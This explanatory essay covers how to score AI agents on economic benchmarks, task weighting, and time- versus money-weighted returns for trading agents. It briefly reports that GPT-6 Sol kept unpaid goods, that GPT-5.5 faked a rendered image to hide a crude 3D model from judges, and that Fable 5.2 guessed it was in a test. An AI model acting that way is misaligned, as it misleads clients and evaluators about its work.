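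GPT-6 Astra led the Vending-Bench leaderboard in September 2026 with an average balance of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) put GPT-6 Sol second with $14,428. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. The three newest models had six runs each. The leaderboard gives a margin of $1,074 either way for Astra and $2,094 for Opus 5, so the gap of about $1,300 between Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 could easily be chance. A higher balance doesn't always mean a better-run business, since GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

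An average balance can obscure a lot. Suppose agent C makes $15,000, $14,000, $13,000 and $12,000 in four runs and loses its $500 in each of two others, while agent D makes $10,500, $10,200, $10,000, $9,900, $9,800 and $9,600 in its six runs.

| Measure (all figures invented) | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean profit | $8,833 | $10,000 |
| Median profit | $12,500 | $9,950 |
| Best run | $15,000 | $10,500 |
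| Mean profit of surviving runs | $13,500 | $10,000 |

D has the higher mean, and C does better on every other measure. The mean is the right measure for someone who would run many of these businesses and bear all the gains and losses. The median describes a typical run but doesn't reflect the size of the worst losses, so C's median would be the same if each collapse had cost $100,000. The best run is useful only to someone who can discard the others without paying for them, which a business owner usually can't. The best result also tends to rise with the number of runs, so the best of six is not comparable with the best of five.

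Averaging only the surviving runs can raise an agent's score when it fails more often. If C's $12,000 run had collapsed as well, the average of its survivors would rise from $13,500 to $14,000, while its true mean would fall to $6,750. The error grows with the length of the test because more runs collapse. With a constant 3% chance of collapse each month, a one-month test loses 3% of its runs and a one-year test loses 31%. Investors face the same problem with performance records that omit failed funds.

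An agent's average can be low even when none of its runs collapse. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese-language report from November, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth on Vending-Bench 2. Fable suspected that it was in a test and recalled details of the benchmark's published paper. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a set-up, bargained weakly, and placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. Such caution can lower profits, and it needs a different remedy from occasional bankruptcies in an agent that usually does well.

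Telling the two apart requires the result of every run and the date of any collapse. It also takes more than a handful of runs. An agent with a 10% chance of collapsing each year would get through six independent one-year runs without a collapse 53% of the time.

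## Weighting a mixed set of tasks by number, hours or money

An average also depends on how much weight each task gets. Dividing passes by attempts gives a six-minute job the same weight as one that takes a week, though people who do this may not think of it as weighting.

Suppose an agent attempts 90 six-minute tasks, nine two-hour tasks and one 40-hour task, several times each. It passes 95% of its runs on the six-minute tasks and 60% on the two-hour tasks, and always fails the 40-hour task. A client would pay $10 for each six-minute task, $200 for each two-hour task and $1,500 for the 40-hour task.

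| Tasks (all figures invented) | Pass rate | Number | Human hours | Total price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-minute | 95% | 90 | 9 | $900 |
| Two-hour | 60% | 9 | 18 | $1,800 |
| 40-hour | 0% | 1 | 40 | $1,500 |
| All tasks | | 100 | 67 | $4,200 |
| Share the agent completes | | 91% | 29% | 46% |

The agent passes 91% of the tasks but completes only 29% of the human hours, because the one task it fails accounts for 60% of the work. Its score rises to 46% when tasks are weighted by price, because the client pays $100 an hour for the shorter jobs but only $37.50 an hour for the long one. If the hourly rate were the same for every task, weighting by price and by hours would give the same score.

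The gap between a weighted score and the plain success rate follows a simple rule. If *s* is the success rate on each task and *w* is its weight, then

weighted score = mean of *s* + Cov(*w*, *s*)/mean of *w*

The covariance, Cov(*w*, *s*), is negative when the agent does worse on heavily weighted tasks and positive when it does better on them. With hours as weights, the second term in the example is −0.62, which lowers the score from 91% to 29%. If success is unrelated to the weights, the covariance is zero and weighting does not change the score, however unequal the weights are.

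### Choosing the weights

Counting tasks equally is right for someone who wants to know how many requests an agent will handle. A help desk manager, for example, may care about the share of customers who get a working answer, regardless of how long the answer would have taken a person. The test must then contain the same mix of requests as the help desk receives.

Hours are the right weights for estimating how much human labour an agent could take over. An employer with the 100 tasks above would still need people for 71% of the work, despite the agent's 91% pass rate. The agent would save less than the remaining 29%, since somebody has to check its results. However, hours don't measure difficulty. Four hundred six-minute tasks contain as much labour as one 40-hour task, but an agent that passes all of them may be unable to do the long one. Similarly, METR's thousand maths problems are not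 equivalent to a thousand-hour task.

Price is the right weight for a business that gets paid only for accepted work and wants to estimate its revenue. To estimate profit, it would have to subtract the cost of running the agent, checking its work and repairing any damage. The prices may fall, because clients are unlikely to keep paying $200 for a job that an agent can do for $5.

Weighting by hours or price makes a score less precise when a few tasks carry most of the weight. If the invented agent passed the 40-hour task, its score by count would rise by one percentage point, but its score by hours would rise from 29% to 89%. A standard measure of this problem is the effective number of tasks, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², which equals the actual number when all the weights are the same. For the 100 invented tasks, it is 2.7 when weighted by hours and 6.7 when weighted by price. The hours-weighted score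 is therefore about as sensitive to chance as a plain average of three tasks.

None of these averages measures capability well by itself. The success rates for each task length contain more information, and readers who have them can calculate the average for a different mix of work.

### Tests built from paid work

SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI released in February 2025, scores agents in money. Its jobs come from the freelance marketplace Upwork. In some, priced from $50 to $32,000, the agent fixes a bug or builds a feature. It succeeds if the finished program passes tests that imitate a user's actions. In others, the agent acts as a manager and succeeds if it chooses the same proposal as the real manager. The agent earns the full price of each job it completes successfully and nothing for the rest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at launch, earned about $400,000 of the available $1 million,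 but that result is now too old to describe current agents.

GDPval, another OpenAI benchmark from 2025, uses economic value to choose its tasks but not to weight them. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that contribute most to US output and picked 44 occupations that pay large total wages and involve mostly computer work. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, and other professionals compared an AI's result with a human's without knowing which was which. The main score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties, so a task from a large occupation counts no more than one from a small occupation. Claude Opus 4.1 led at launch with just under half, and OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

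The Remote Labor Index also counts its projects equally. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the benchmark contains 240 projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional labour and more than $140,000 in value. An average project would therefore take about 25 hours and cost about $600. The automation rate is the share of projects on which human judges find the agent's work at least as good as what a paid professional delivered.

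*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reported a top automation rate of 2.5%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) gives the top score as 16.1%. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2.

The increase reflects a stronger setup as well as better models. The Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale Labs, let the newer models operate more than 30 professional programs on a Linux desktop and work for up to 24 hours. A second agent criticised each result as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic accepted it or the money ran out.

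The projects Fable 5 passed may have been cheaper or more expensive than average, so its automation rate of 15.8% doesn't mean it could earn 15.8% of the $140,000. The rate is an even weaker guide to profit because it leaves out costs. The spending limit per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two models. If Fable 5 spent the full amount every time, each accepted project would cost about $950, more than the average project's price. The true cost of the runs is lower, since the Center for AI Safety set the limit high enough for most runs to finish within it, but checking the results to find the one in six that is good would add to the cost.

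Judging the work takes some skill. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to agree with human judges on older models. On newer models its scores were far too high: 17.9% for GPT-5.5, where people gave 6.3%, and 18.8% for Opus 4.8, where people gave 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, although its 3D model was crude and untextured, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D model. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help to track progress, but errors of this size would be larger than most differences between weighting schemes.

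Even accurate scores on paid work may not predict whether an agent can do a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the benchmarks GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not show that an agent could fully replace someone in a profession.

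### Why price is a poor substitute for difficulty

Clients publish task prices, so using price as a stand-in for length would avoid having to hire people to time the work. As noted earlier, though, success on SWE-Lancer did not fall as prices rose. It should have fallen if price were a decent guide to the hours an engineer would need, as METR's note on the limits of time horizons expected, and if long tasks were harder for agents.

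One explanation is that prices don't track hours very well. A client may pay more because the job is urgent, few freelancers can do it, or the client bargained badly. Another explanation is that the hours a person needs don't track difficulty for AI on this kind of work. The Remote Labor Index gives some support to the second explanation. The professionals who did its projects recorded their times, and the tested models' success rate stays flat or rises slightly as projects get longer. Current agents can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours.

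The flat line is not very precise. Fable 5's 15.8% is about 38 successful projects and GPT-5.5's 6.3% is about 15, so there are few successes at each project length. A downward slope might appear once agents pass more projects. For now, the Center for AI Safety finds that a time-horizon curve fits the data poorly, and reports only the automation rate.

A "price horizon" would fail on SWE-Lancer for the same reason. If an agent passes 40% of jobs at every price, its success curve is flat and never crosses 50%. If chance tilts the curve slightly, it could cross 50% at almost any price. The lack of correlation also means the share of money earned should be close to the share of jobs passed, apart from luck on a few expensive jobs. Reporting a score in dollars shows what the work is worth but doesn't make the test harder.

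The price of a job also leaves out the cost of attempting it. In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon, a measure that includes this cost. It adds the costs of tokens, computing for experiments and human labour, and finds the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents (METR, 2026). METR first tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour, for each 1% improvement, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Most of that time went into ideas that didn't work.

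Agents could spend up to $10,000 per run and started from a version that people had already improved 77 times. Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. People had put an estimated $250,000 of effort into the project, so agents were competitive for only a very small part of it. METR did not test the next generation of models, which includes Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, or people working with agents.

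The Decoder reports that in METR's earlier tests, agents often solved cheap, simple tasks faster than people but fell behind as budgets grew. Expensive experiments may be part of the reason. An agent can make up for poor judgement by running a cheap test a hundred times, but if each test costs $500, it has to choose its experiments well, and METR has found agents weaker at judgement than at coding. Newsroom America reports that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations in one of its tasks useful, although METR now rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations.

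### Work that people choose to delegate

A benchmark designer doesn't have to choose the mix of tasks if it comes from real use, but that mix changes over time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) covers tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to agents. Between March and October 2026, the rate of success without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

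These rates are lower than we would expect from METR's suite. On METR's curve, an agent with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, roughly the values for Opus 4.6, should pass about 70% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI had stronger models than Opus 4.6 by October. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones, which are easier to verify, though Newsroom America notes that people disagree about what the gap means. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while a researcher may leave out information or change the goal halfway through.

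The results also depend on what counts as a success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention, so counting assisted successes would more than double the number of successes in that group, compared with counting only unassisted ones. If outcomes are easier to establish for simple tasks, leaving out the uncertain ones also makes agents look better than they are.

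OpenAI warns that the rise from 23% to 46% may not be due only to better agents, because researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Grouping tasks by length doesn't solve this, since two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. A change in the tasks can raise or lower the percentage, as two invented cases show.

| Month and case (all figures invented) | Easy tasks passed | Hard tasks passed | Share of tasks that are easy | Overall success |
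|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, first case | 80% | 10% | 20% | 24% |
| October, same agents but easier work | 80% | 10% | 50% | 45% |
| March, second case | 80% | 10% | 80% | 66% |
| October, better agents but harder work | 90% | 25% | 40% | 51% |

In the first case, overall success nearly doubles even though the agents haven't improved. In the second, it falls by 15 percentage points even though the agents have become better at both kinds of task. People who trust an agent more may well give it harder work, so a company's success rate could stall while its agents are improving quickly.

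OpenAI's September report hints at two changes that would move the average success rate in opposite directions. It describes researchers delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would tend to lower the rate. It also shows notable growth in the use of agents to monitor training runs, work at which they later succeeded 79% of the time. If monitoring made up a larger share of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October than in March, that alone would have raised the average. The September breakdown measures tokens rather than the number of tasks, so it can't be used to calculate the size of either effect.

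One remedy is to hold the mix fixed, as health statisticians do when they compare death rates in countries with older and younger populations. In the second invented case, applying October's success rates to March's mix gives 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 25%, or 77%, which correctly shows an improvement over March's 66%. The method requires sorting tasks by difficulty as well as length, without using the agents' own success to judge difficulty.

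A more direct test would be to save a random sample of the tasks delegated in March, with their original files and instructions, and give them to October's agents. The difference in success would then come from the agents and their software. But a sample from March would contain few of the jobs that researchers considered too hard to delegate at the time, and later progress on those jobs may matter most.

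## Time-weighted and money-weighted returns

Weights also affect the record of a single agent that trades or runs a business, because the amount of money it manages can change from week to week. Some of the change comes from its own gains and losses, and the rest comes from deposits and withdrawals, which are called external cash flows. Investors have two standard ways to calculate a return when there are external cash flows, and one can give a positive return when the other gives a negative one.

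The time-weighted return links the growth of each period, whatever amount was in the account at the time. To calculate it, the tester values the account at every deposit or withdrawal and starts a new period there. If *B* is the value at the start of a period, just after any deposit, and *E* is the value at its end, just before the next one, then over *n* periods

time-weighted return = (*E*₁/*B*₁) × (*E*₂/*B*₂) × … × (*E*ₙ/*B*ₙ) − 1

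The money-weighted return is the single rate that accounts for the size and timing of every flow. Portfolio Optimizer's *The Mathematics of Portfolio Return* equates it with the internal rate of return used throughout finance, the rate that reconciles the starting value and the later flows with the final value. If an account starts with *V*₀, receives deposits *C*₁ to *C*ₙ at times *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, and is worth *V* at time *T*, the money-weighted return is the *r* that solves

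*V*₀(1 + *r*)^*T* + *C*₁(1 + *r*)^(*T* − *t*₁) + … + *C*ₙ(1 + *r*)^(*T* − *t*ₙ) = *V*

Withdrawals count as negative deposits.

### A 20% gain that lost $150

Suppose an agent starts with $100 and turns it into $150 in week one. Its operator then adds $850, bringing the account to $1,000. In week two the agent loses 20%, leaving $800. The growth factors for the two weeks are 1.5 and 0.8, which multiply to 1.2, so the time-weighted return is +20%. But the operator put in $950 and has $800 left, a loss of $150.

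For the money-weighted return, the first $100 was in the account for two weeks and the $850 for one, so

100(1 + *r*)² + 850(1 + *r*) = 800

The solution is 1 + *r* = 0.855, a loss of about 14.5% a week. At that rate, the $100 would have shrunk to $73 and the $850 to $727, for a total of $800. The time-weighted return of +20% covers both weeks and is equivalent to +9.5% a week.

Both figures are correct. A dollar that stayed in the account from start to finish became $1.20, so the time-weighted return is the one to use for judging the agent's trading. The money-weighted return measures the result on the operator's money, most of which arrived just before the bad week.

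Thinking Ahead Institute's *Whose performance matters more?* works through almost the same case, with years instead of weeks and a deposit of $100. Varying only the deposit changes the money-weighted return a great deal.

| Deposit after week one (all figures invented) | Final balance | Gain or loss | Time-weighted return per week | Money-weighted return per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $120 | +$20 | +9.5% | +9.5% |
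| $100 | $200 | $0 | +9.5% | 0% |
| $850 | $800 | −$150 | +9.5% | −14.5% |

The two returns can also disagree in the other direction. If an agent loses its whole $100 in week one, gets $850 from its operator and makes 50% in week two, the operator is $325 ahead and the money-weighted return is about +30% a week. The time-weighted return is −100%, because the first week's growth factor is zero and the product stays zero whatever the agent earns later. A time-weighted record therefore can't usefully continue after a bankruptcy, even if the operator refills the account.

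Money-weighting has a different flaw, in that its equation can have several solutions. Suppose an agent turns $100 into $340 in week one and the operator withdraws $330. The remaining $10 earns nothing in week two, after which the operator deposits $362, and the account ends week three at $132. The gains and losses cancel exactly, yet returns of 0%, 10% and 20% a week all solve the equation. This requires very large flows in both directions, so it should be rare, but reporting the dollar gain beside the rate would reveal the problem.

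### How pension funds came to use time-weighting

In the 1960s, American pension funds calculated returns using a mix of methods, most of them wrong, according to *Overselling time weighting*, by the performance-measurement consultancy The Spaulding Group. In 1966 Peter Dietz published a method that reduced the effect of deposits and withdrawals on calculated returns. Williamson (1966), in *Pension Funds*, a review of Dietz's book, doubted the method's assumptions and thought a more reliable one existed. Sieff (1966), in *Measuring Investment Performance*, described a way of comparing funds by the value of a unit, regardless of how much money flowed in or out.

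The term "time-weighted" comes from a 1968 study by the Bank Administration Institute (BAI), whose purpose was to compare pension funds. *The BAI Interest Rate* (Berin, 1971) repeats one of its examples. Two funds of $1 million each earn an annual rate of 1% for six months and 29% for the next six, but one receives another $1 million halfway through the year. The money-weighted return is 15% for the fund with no deposit and about 19.5% for the other, although the managers did equally well. The BAI considered this unfair and proposed 15% for both, the average of 1% and 29%.

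The study called the rate time-weighted because it averages the rates for the periods between cash flows, weighted by the length of each period. The Spaulding Group's *A bit of trivia* (2016) calls the name misleading because everyone now multiplies growth factors instead. But the rates in the BAI's example compound continuously, and averaging such rates over time gives the same answer as multiplying growth factors. In the invented case, the natural logarithms of 1.5 and 0.8 are 0.405 and −0.223. Their average is 0.091, which corresponds to growth of 9.5% a week, as before.

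The BAI study credited time-weighting with removing the effect of deposits and withdrawals, but did not show that it was the only method that could. *Axiomatic Characterization of the Time-Weighted Rate of Return* (1971) proved that the time-weighted return is the only well-behaved rate of return with this property. Anyone who wants a return that an operator's deposits cannot change therefore has little choice but to use it.

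### The industry's rules

The Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS) are a voluntary code for investment firms that present their records to prospective clients. CFA Institute's *GIPS Standards Handbook for Firms* (2020) makes the time-weighted return the default, on the grounds that clients usually decide when money moves and managers should not get credit or blame for those decisions. A firm may present money-weighted returns instead only if it controls the external cash flows and the fund also meets at least one of these conditions:

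- it is closed-end, so investors can't add or withdraw money whenever they like;
- it has a fixed life;
- it has a fixed commitment, a sum that investors promise in advance and the manager calls on when needed;
- investments that are hard to sell are a significant part of its strategy.

Many private-market funds qualify, because choosing when to call in investors' money is part of the manager's job. Other firms may add a money-weighted return only as supplementary information. A firm has to keep to the type of return it chose unless it has a compelling reason to change, such as converting a closed-end fund into an open one. This stops it from switching to whichever figure looks better that year.

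These rules do not cover reports to existing clients. CFA Institute's *Q & A Database* says that a firm may give an existing client money-weighted returns, since they can help the client understand how the timing of deposits affected the result. It adds that they are less useful for comparing managers.

### The argument over time-weighting

The Spaulding Group's *10 Key points about rates of return* (2014) proposes a simpler rule: time-weighting is for judging managers who don't control the cash flows, and money-weighting is for everything else, including showing clients how they did. At the time, GIPS required time-weighting outside private equity and certain property funds, even for a manager who controlled the flows. The 2020 edition of GIPS moved closer to this rule by allowing money-weighting for any kind of asset, but kept the conditions on the type of fund, so a manager who controls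 deposits into an ordinary portfolio of listed shares must still present a time-weighted return.

The Spaulding Group's *How to assess a pension fund's performance* (2017) describes an invented pension fund that needs to earn 1% in a year. Its time-weighted return is 1.02%, slightly above both its target and a market benchmark of 0.98%. Its money-weighted return is −0.04%, and it has lost $21,000. The managers beat the market, yet the fund has less money to pay pensions with. The Spaulding Group is a consultancy that helps firms adopt money-weighted methods, so it has an interest in favoring them, but its examples are sound. It acknowledges that this one is extreme, and a fund rarely loses money in a year with a positive time-weighted return.

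A gap between the two returns is common, however, because investors tend to add money after good years and withdraw it after bad ones. If good performance doesn't last, most of the money is invested during the worse years. The Thinking Ahead Institute points out that time-weighted returns then tend to look better than investors' actual experience. Actuaries Digital's *Time-Weighted Return* reports that Kerr Neilson, then chief executive of Platinum Asset Management, told investors that its long-term return was 13% a year but that the average client had earned only about half of that.

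The investment-software company Confluence defends time-weighting and calls the manager's control of cash flows a "spurious argument" for money-weighting. It objects that a money-weighted return describes a constant rate of growth that no real investment has. It also argues that managers would make the same decisions with a different amount of money, so the amount shouldn't affect their score. Its main concern is attribution, or dividing a return among the decisions that produced it. In one of its examples, a manager holds the same two securities as the benchmark, with identical performance in both. All the extra return must come from how much the manager held of each, but money-weighted attribution attributes most of it to picking better securities.

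That is a good reason to avoid money-weighting in attribution, but a weaker one for the account as a whole, where the only decision to assess may be when to bring in more money. The claim that the amount doesn't affect decisions is also more plausible for a large fund than for a small business. An agent running a shop on $500 may not be able to place the wholesale orders it would place with $5,000.

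In practice, the two sides are closer than they sound, and mostly disagree about which figure should come first. Confluence accepts that firms can calculate both returns for a whole portfolio and describe the difference as a client timing effect, though it notes that other factors contribute. The Spaulding Group's *When the labels don't matter* (2017) praises nearly the same proposal. Szudejko (2017), in *Using Brinson Attribution to Explain the Differences between Time-Weighted (TWR) and Money-Weighted*, recommends adding a reconciliation whenever the two returns differ.

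### Applying the control test to AI agents

GIPS was written for firms, but its central test, whether the manager controls the cash flows, works for agents too.

In the simplest arrangement, a fixed account, nobody adds or withdraws money during the test. Time-weighted and money-weighted returns are then equal, because there is only one period and both formulas reduce to the final value divided by the starting value, minus one. In HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*, for example, ten models each received $100,000 in April 2026 and traded currencies, metals and a stock index at live prices. After six weeks, their returns ranged from +9.9% for Alibaba's Qwen to −15.1% for DeepSeek.

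If the operator adds money after good weeks, the time-weighted return is the fair measure of the agent. The money-weighted return also depends on the operator's decisions, and the gap between the two returns mostly reflects the operator's timing. In the invented case, the agent did nothing to bring $850 into the account just before a bad week. But if the agent writes a weekly report asking for more capital, it has some influence over the cash flows without controlling them, and an operator who followed its advice would want both figures.

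An agent that decides when to draw capital should be judged by its money-weighted return, because its timing is part of its performance. If the agent in the example had called for the $850 itself, the −14.5% a week would be its own result. To use a money-weighted return under GIPS, the operator would probably have to promise a fixed sum in advance, whereas Spaulding's rule requires only that the agent control the timing.

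The time-weighted return is also easy to manipulate in this arrangement. If the operator deposits all $950 on the first day and the agent trades with only $100 in week one, the account holds $1,000 after that week and $800 after week two. The agent makes the same trades and loses the same $150, but its time-weighted return is now −15.8% instead of +20%, because the idle cash counts as part of the account. A developer could get the better figure by keeping the agent's reserve in a separate account and recording each transfer as a deposit. Confluence is right that time-weighting can capture a manager's timing, but only when the reserve is inside the account.

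| Arrangement | Who decides when money moves | Return for judging the agent | Use of the other return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed account | Nobody, after the start | Either, since they agree | None |
| Operator adds money after good weeks | The operator | Time-weighted | Shows how the operator's money did |
| Agent draws capital when it chooses | The agent | Money-weighted | Shows its trading apart from its timing |

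Businesses are harder to measure than trading accounts because a time-weighted return needs a value for the whole business at every deposit. Listed shares have a market price every trading day, but a shop with half its stock unsold doesn't. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) avoids the problem by starting each agent with $1 million, letting it run a simulated software company for 500 days, and scoring only the cash at the end. This is simple and fair between agents, but it gives no credit for customers who would have kept paying after day 500. If an operator added money halfway through such a test, a money-weighted return would be more practical because it would still need a valuation only at the start and the end, even though it would be affected by the timing of a deposit the agent didn't control.

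### What a leaderboard should disclose

A leaderboard of fixed accounts needs to publish little more than the starting capital, the final value and the dates. If money can move in or out, it should also publish the date and size of every external cash flow, who decided on each one, and how much capital the agent could call on, including any reserve outside the account. Readers can then calculate both returns and see whether someone has chosen the account's boundary to make the agent look better. The leaderboard should publish both returns itself, for the same dates and in the same units, next to the gain or loss in dollars. Bagot and Armitage, in *What has the fund manager done for me?*, argue for reporting value in money because a time-weighted return can't show what a manager added to one investor's wealth.

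Leaving a deposit or withdrawal out of the ledger can badly distort the return. In the invented case, without the $850 deposit, the account would seem to rise from $150 to $800 in week two, turning a 20% loss into a 433% gain. *OOM-RL II* (2026), a study of a stock-trading account that uses software built by AI agents, keeps a ledger of deposits and withdrawals and adjusts each day's return for them, treating the money as present from the start of the day. Its code treats a missing entry as zero, which is safe only if the ledger is complete.

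A human also intervened in the same account, and adjusting for cash flows would not remove the effect on returns. On 27 February the operator sold part of the holdings for reasons unrelated to the trading strategy. According to the study, this does not imply any withdrawal beyond those in the ledger. If the proceeds of such a sale stay in the account as cash, there is no external cash flow, so both returns include the effect of the human's decision as if it were the agent's. A leaderboard should therefore list human trades as well as deposits.

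It should also state who pays for running the model, since neither return includes bills that the operator pays from another account. At $10 a week, those bills would use up the $20 profit that the invented agent makes when it receives no deposit. It should choose the main figure before the test starts, for the same reason GIPS forbids switching. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) recommends comparing each agent with simple strategies over the same days, and this comparison is needed whichever return is used.

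### An analogy with passes and failures

Pass-or-fail tasks have no cash flows, but the number of tasks an agent receives can change like the money in an account, so the two kinds of return apply only by analogy. Suppose an agent passes nine of ten tasks in week one, so its operator gives it 90 in week two, of which it passes 45. The average of the two weekly success rates is 70%, which resembles a time-weighted return because each week counts equally, however many tasks the operator sends. The success rate over all 100 tasks is 54%, which resembles a money-weighted return because each task counts equally, giving the second week more weight.

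The control test also applies to agents. An agent that cannot refuse work should not lose credit because most of its tasks arrived in a bad week. If an agent chooses its jobs, the rate over all its tasks also reflects the quality of those choices. Neither average corrects for changes in the difficulty of delegated tasks. The 70% average gives ten tasks as much weight as ninety, so chance affects it more.

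The analogy does not extend to compounding. A trading loss leaves less money for the next trade, which is why the time-weighted formula multiplies growth factors, but a failed task normally does not affect the next one. Multiplying weekly pass rates of 90% and 50% gives 45%, which is the chance of passing one task from each week if the outcomes are independent, not the agent's average performance. A single week at −100% also makes the time-weighted return −100% permanently, whereas a week with no passes does not erase the passes of other weeks.

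Failures can compound within a single long task. In *CEO-BENCH*, money wasted on advertising cannot be spent on developing the product, unhappy customers damage the company's reputation with others, and the run ends if cash falls below zero. Most of the models Chen and colleagues tested often went bankrupt before day 500. Five hundred separate one-day tasks would not have measured this compounding, because each would have started with a fresh balance.

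## Judging trading agents on short and long records

Compounding also makes it easy to exaggerate a short trading record. Annualising a return means working out what it would be if it continued at the same pace for a year. If an agent gains *C* over *T* trading days, and a year has 252 of them, then

annualised return = (1 + *C*)^(252/*T*) − 1

If an agent gains 2% in one day, annualizing that return means compounding it over 252 trading days. Since 1.02²⁵² is about 147, $1,000 would become $147,000. A 2% daily loss, compounded the same way, would leave about $6. One day's return gives no reason to expect 251 more like it. The handbook for the GIPS standards states, "Returns for periods of less than one year must not be annualized." Under this CFA Institute rule, a firm less than a year old may publish its return since it started, but may not annualize it.

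### A faster rate or a larger gain

Suppose agent E gains 20% in a month and agent F gains 100% in two years (invented figures, with no deposits or withdrawals). F would rank first on a leaderboard of total gains, but E would rank first if the leaderboard used monthly rates, because F averaged only 2.9% a month, compounded.

E would have to average about 2.2% a month for the next 23 months to match F's doubling, and one good month is little evidence that it will. A fairer comparison covers only the month when both agents were trading, because they faced the same market. F may have gained 25% in that month.

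### How long a record has to be

Returns also depend on how much risk an agent takes. The Sharpe ratio divides the average return, after subtracting what a safe investment such as short-term government debt would have paid, by how much returns vary from day to day:

Sharpe ratio = √252 × (mean daily return − daily risk-free rate)/standard deviation of daily returns

The factor √252 converts the daily ratio to a yearly one. An agent that beats the safe investment by 10% a year on average, with a yearly standard deviation of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 1.

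A measured ratio may be luck. The average of *n* daily returns has a standard error of *s*/√*n*, where *s* is their standard deviation. Dividing the average excess return by its standard error gives the t-statistic, which works out as

t = Sharpe ratio × √(length of the record in years)

Researchers usually want a t-statistic of at least 2, which an agent with no skill would reach only about 2% of the time. An agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would take about four years to reach it.

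| Length of record (calculated for a true Sharpe ratio of 1) | Typical t-statistic | Chance of doing worse than the safe investment |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.2 | 42% |
| Six months | 0.7 | 24% |
| One year | 1.0 | 16% |
| Four years | 2.0 | 2% |

After four years, an agent with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 has only a 50% chance of a t-statistic above 2, because its typical t-statistic is 2 and half of its possible results fall below that. To have the same chance, an agent with a ratio of 2 would need one year, and one with a ratio of 0.5 would need 16. The calculation assumes that daily returns are independent and that the agent's skill never changes, so real records may have to be longer.

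Telling two agents apart can take even longer. If one has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 and the other 0.5, with equal volatility and uncorrelated returns, it typically takes 32 years for the difference to reach a t-statistic of 2. If they trade the same market and their returns have a correlation of 0.9, it takes about three years, because most of the luck affects both agents and cancels out in the comparison. This is a strong reason to test agents on the same assets over the same dates.

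### Live contests between language models

Nof1, an AI research lab, runs Alpha Arena, a live trading contest with real money. The first season began on 18 October 2025 and lasted 17 days. Six models each traded $10,000 in cryptocurrency futures, with leverage that allowed bets worth up to 20 times the money behind them. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gained 22.3% and DeepSeek v3.1 gained 4.9%, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 30.8%, Grok 4 lost 45.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 56.7% and GPT-5 lost 62.7%.

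Cryptocurrency markets never close, so returns are annualised over 365 days. On that basis, Qwen's gain would be about 7,500%, and GPT-5's $10,000 would shrink to less than a thousandth of a cent.

For an agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, 17 days of trading gives a typical t-statistic of 0.2. Reaching 2 would take a Sharpe ratio above 9. Ross explains in *Zero alpha* that the models could act every three minutes, which allows about 8,000 decisions. That many decisions would make the result more convincing only if they were separate, profitable bets, and then the Sharpe ratio would be very high. Thousands of decisions about whether to keep holding bitcoin are close to a single bet.

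The next round, Season 1.5, ran from 20 November to early December 2025. Eight models traded tokens that track US technology stocks and the Nasdaq index. Each model had four $10,000 accounts: one with no extra restrictions, one with strict limits on losses, one that let the model see its rivals' results, and one with looser limits on leverage. Only 6 of the 32 accounts made money, and all 32 together lost about a third of their starting money.

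Grok 4.20, a successor to the model that had lost 45% in the first season, won. It gained 34.6% in the account where it could see its rivals, but only 12.1% across all four of its accounts. The new model may be better, the new market may have suited it, or it may have been lucky. The 32 accounts in the contest don't settle this, because they all traded the same few assets over the same few weeks.

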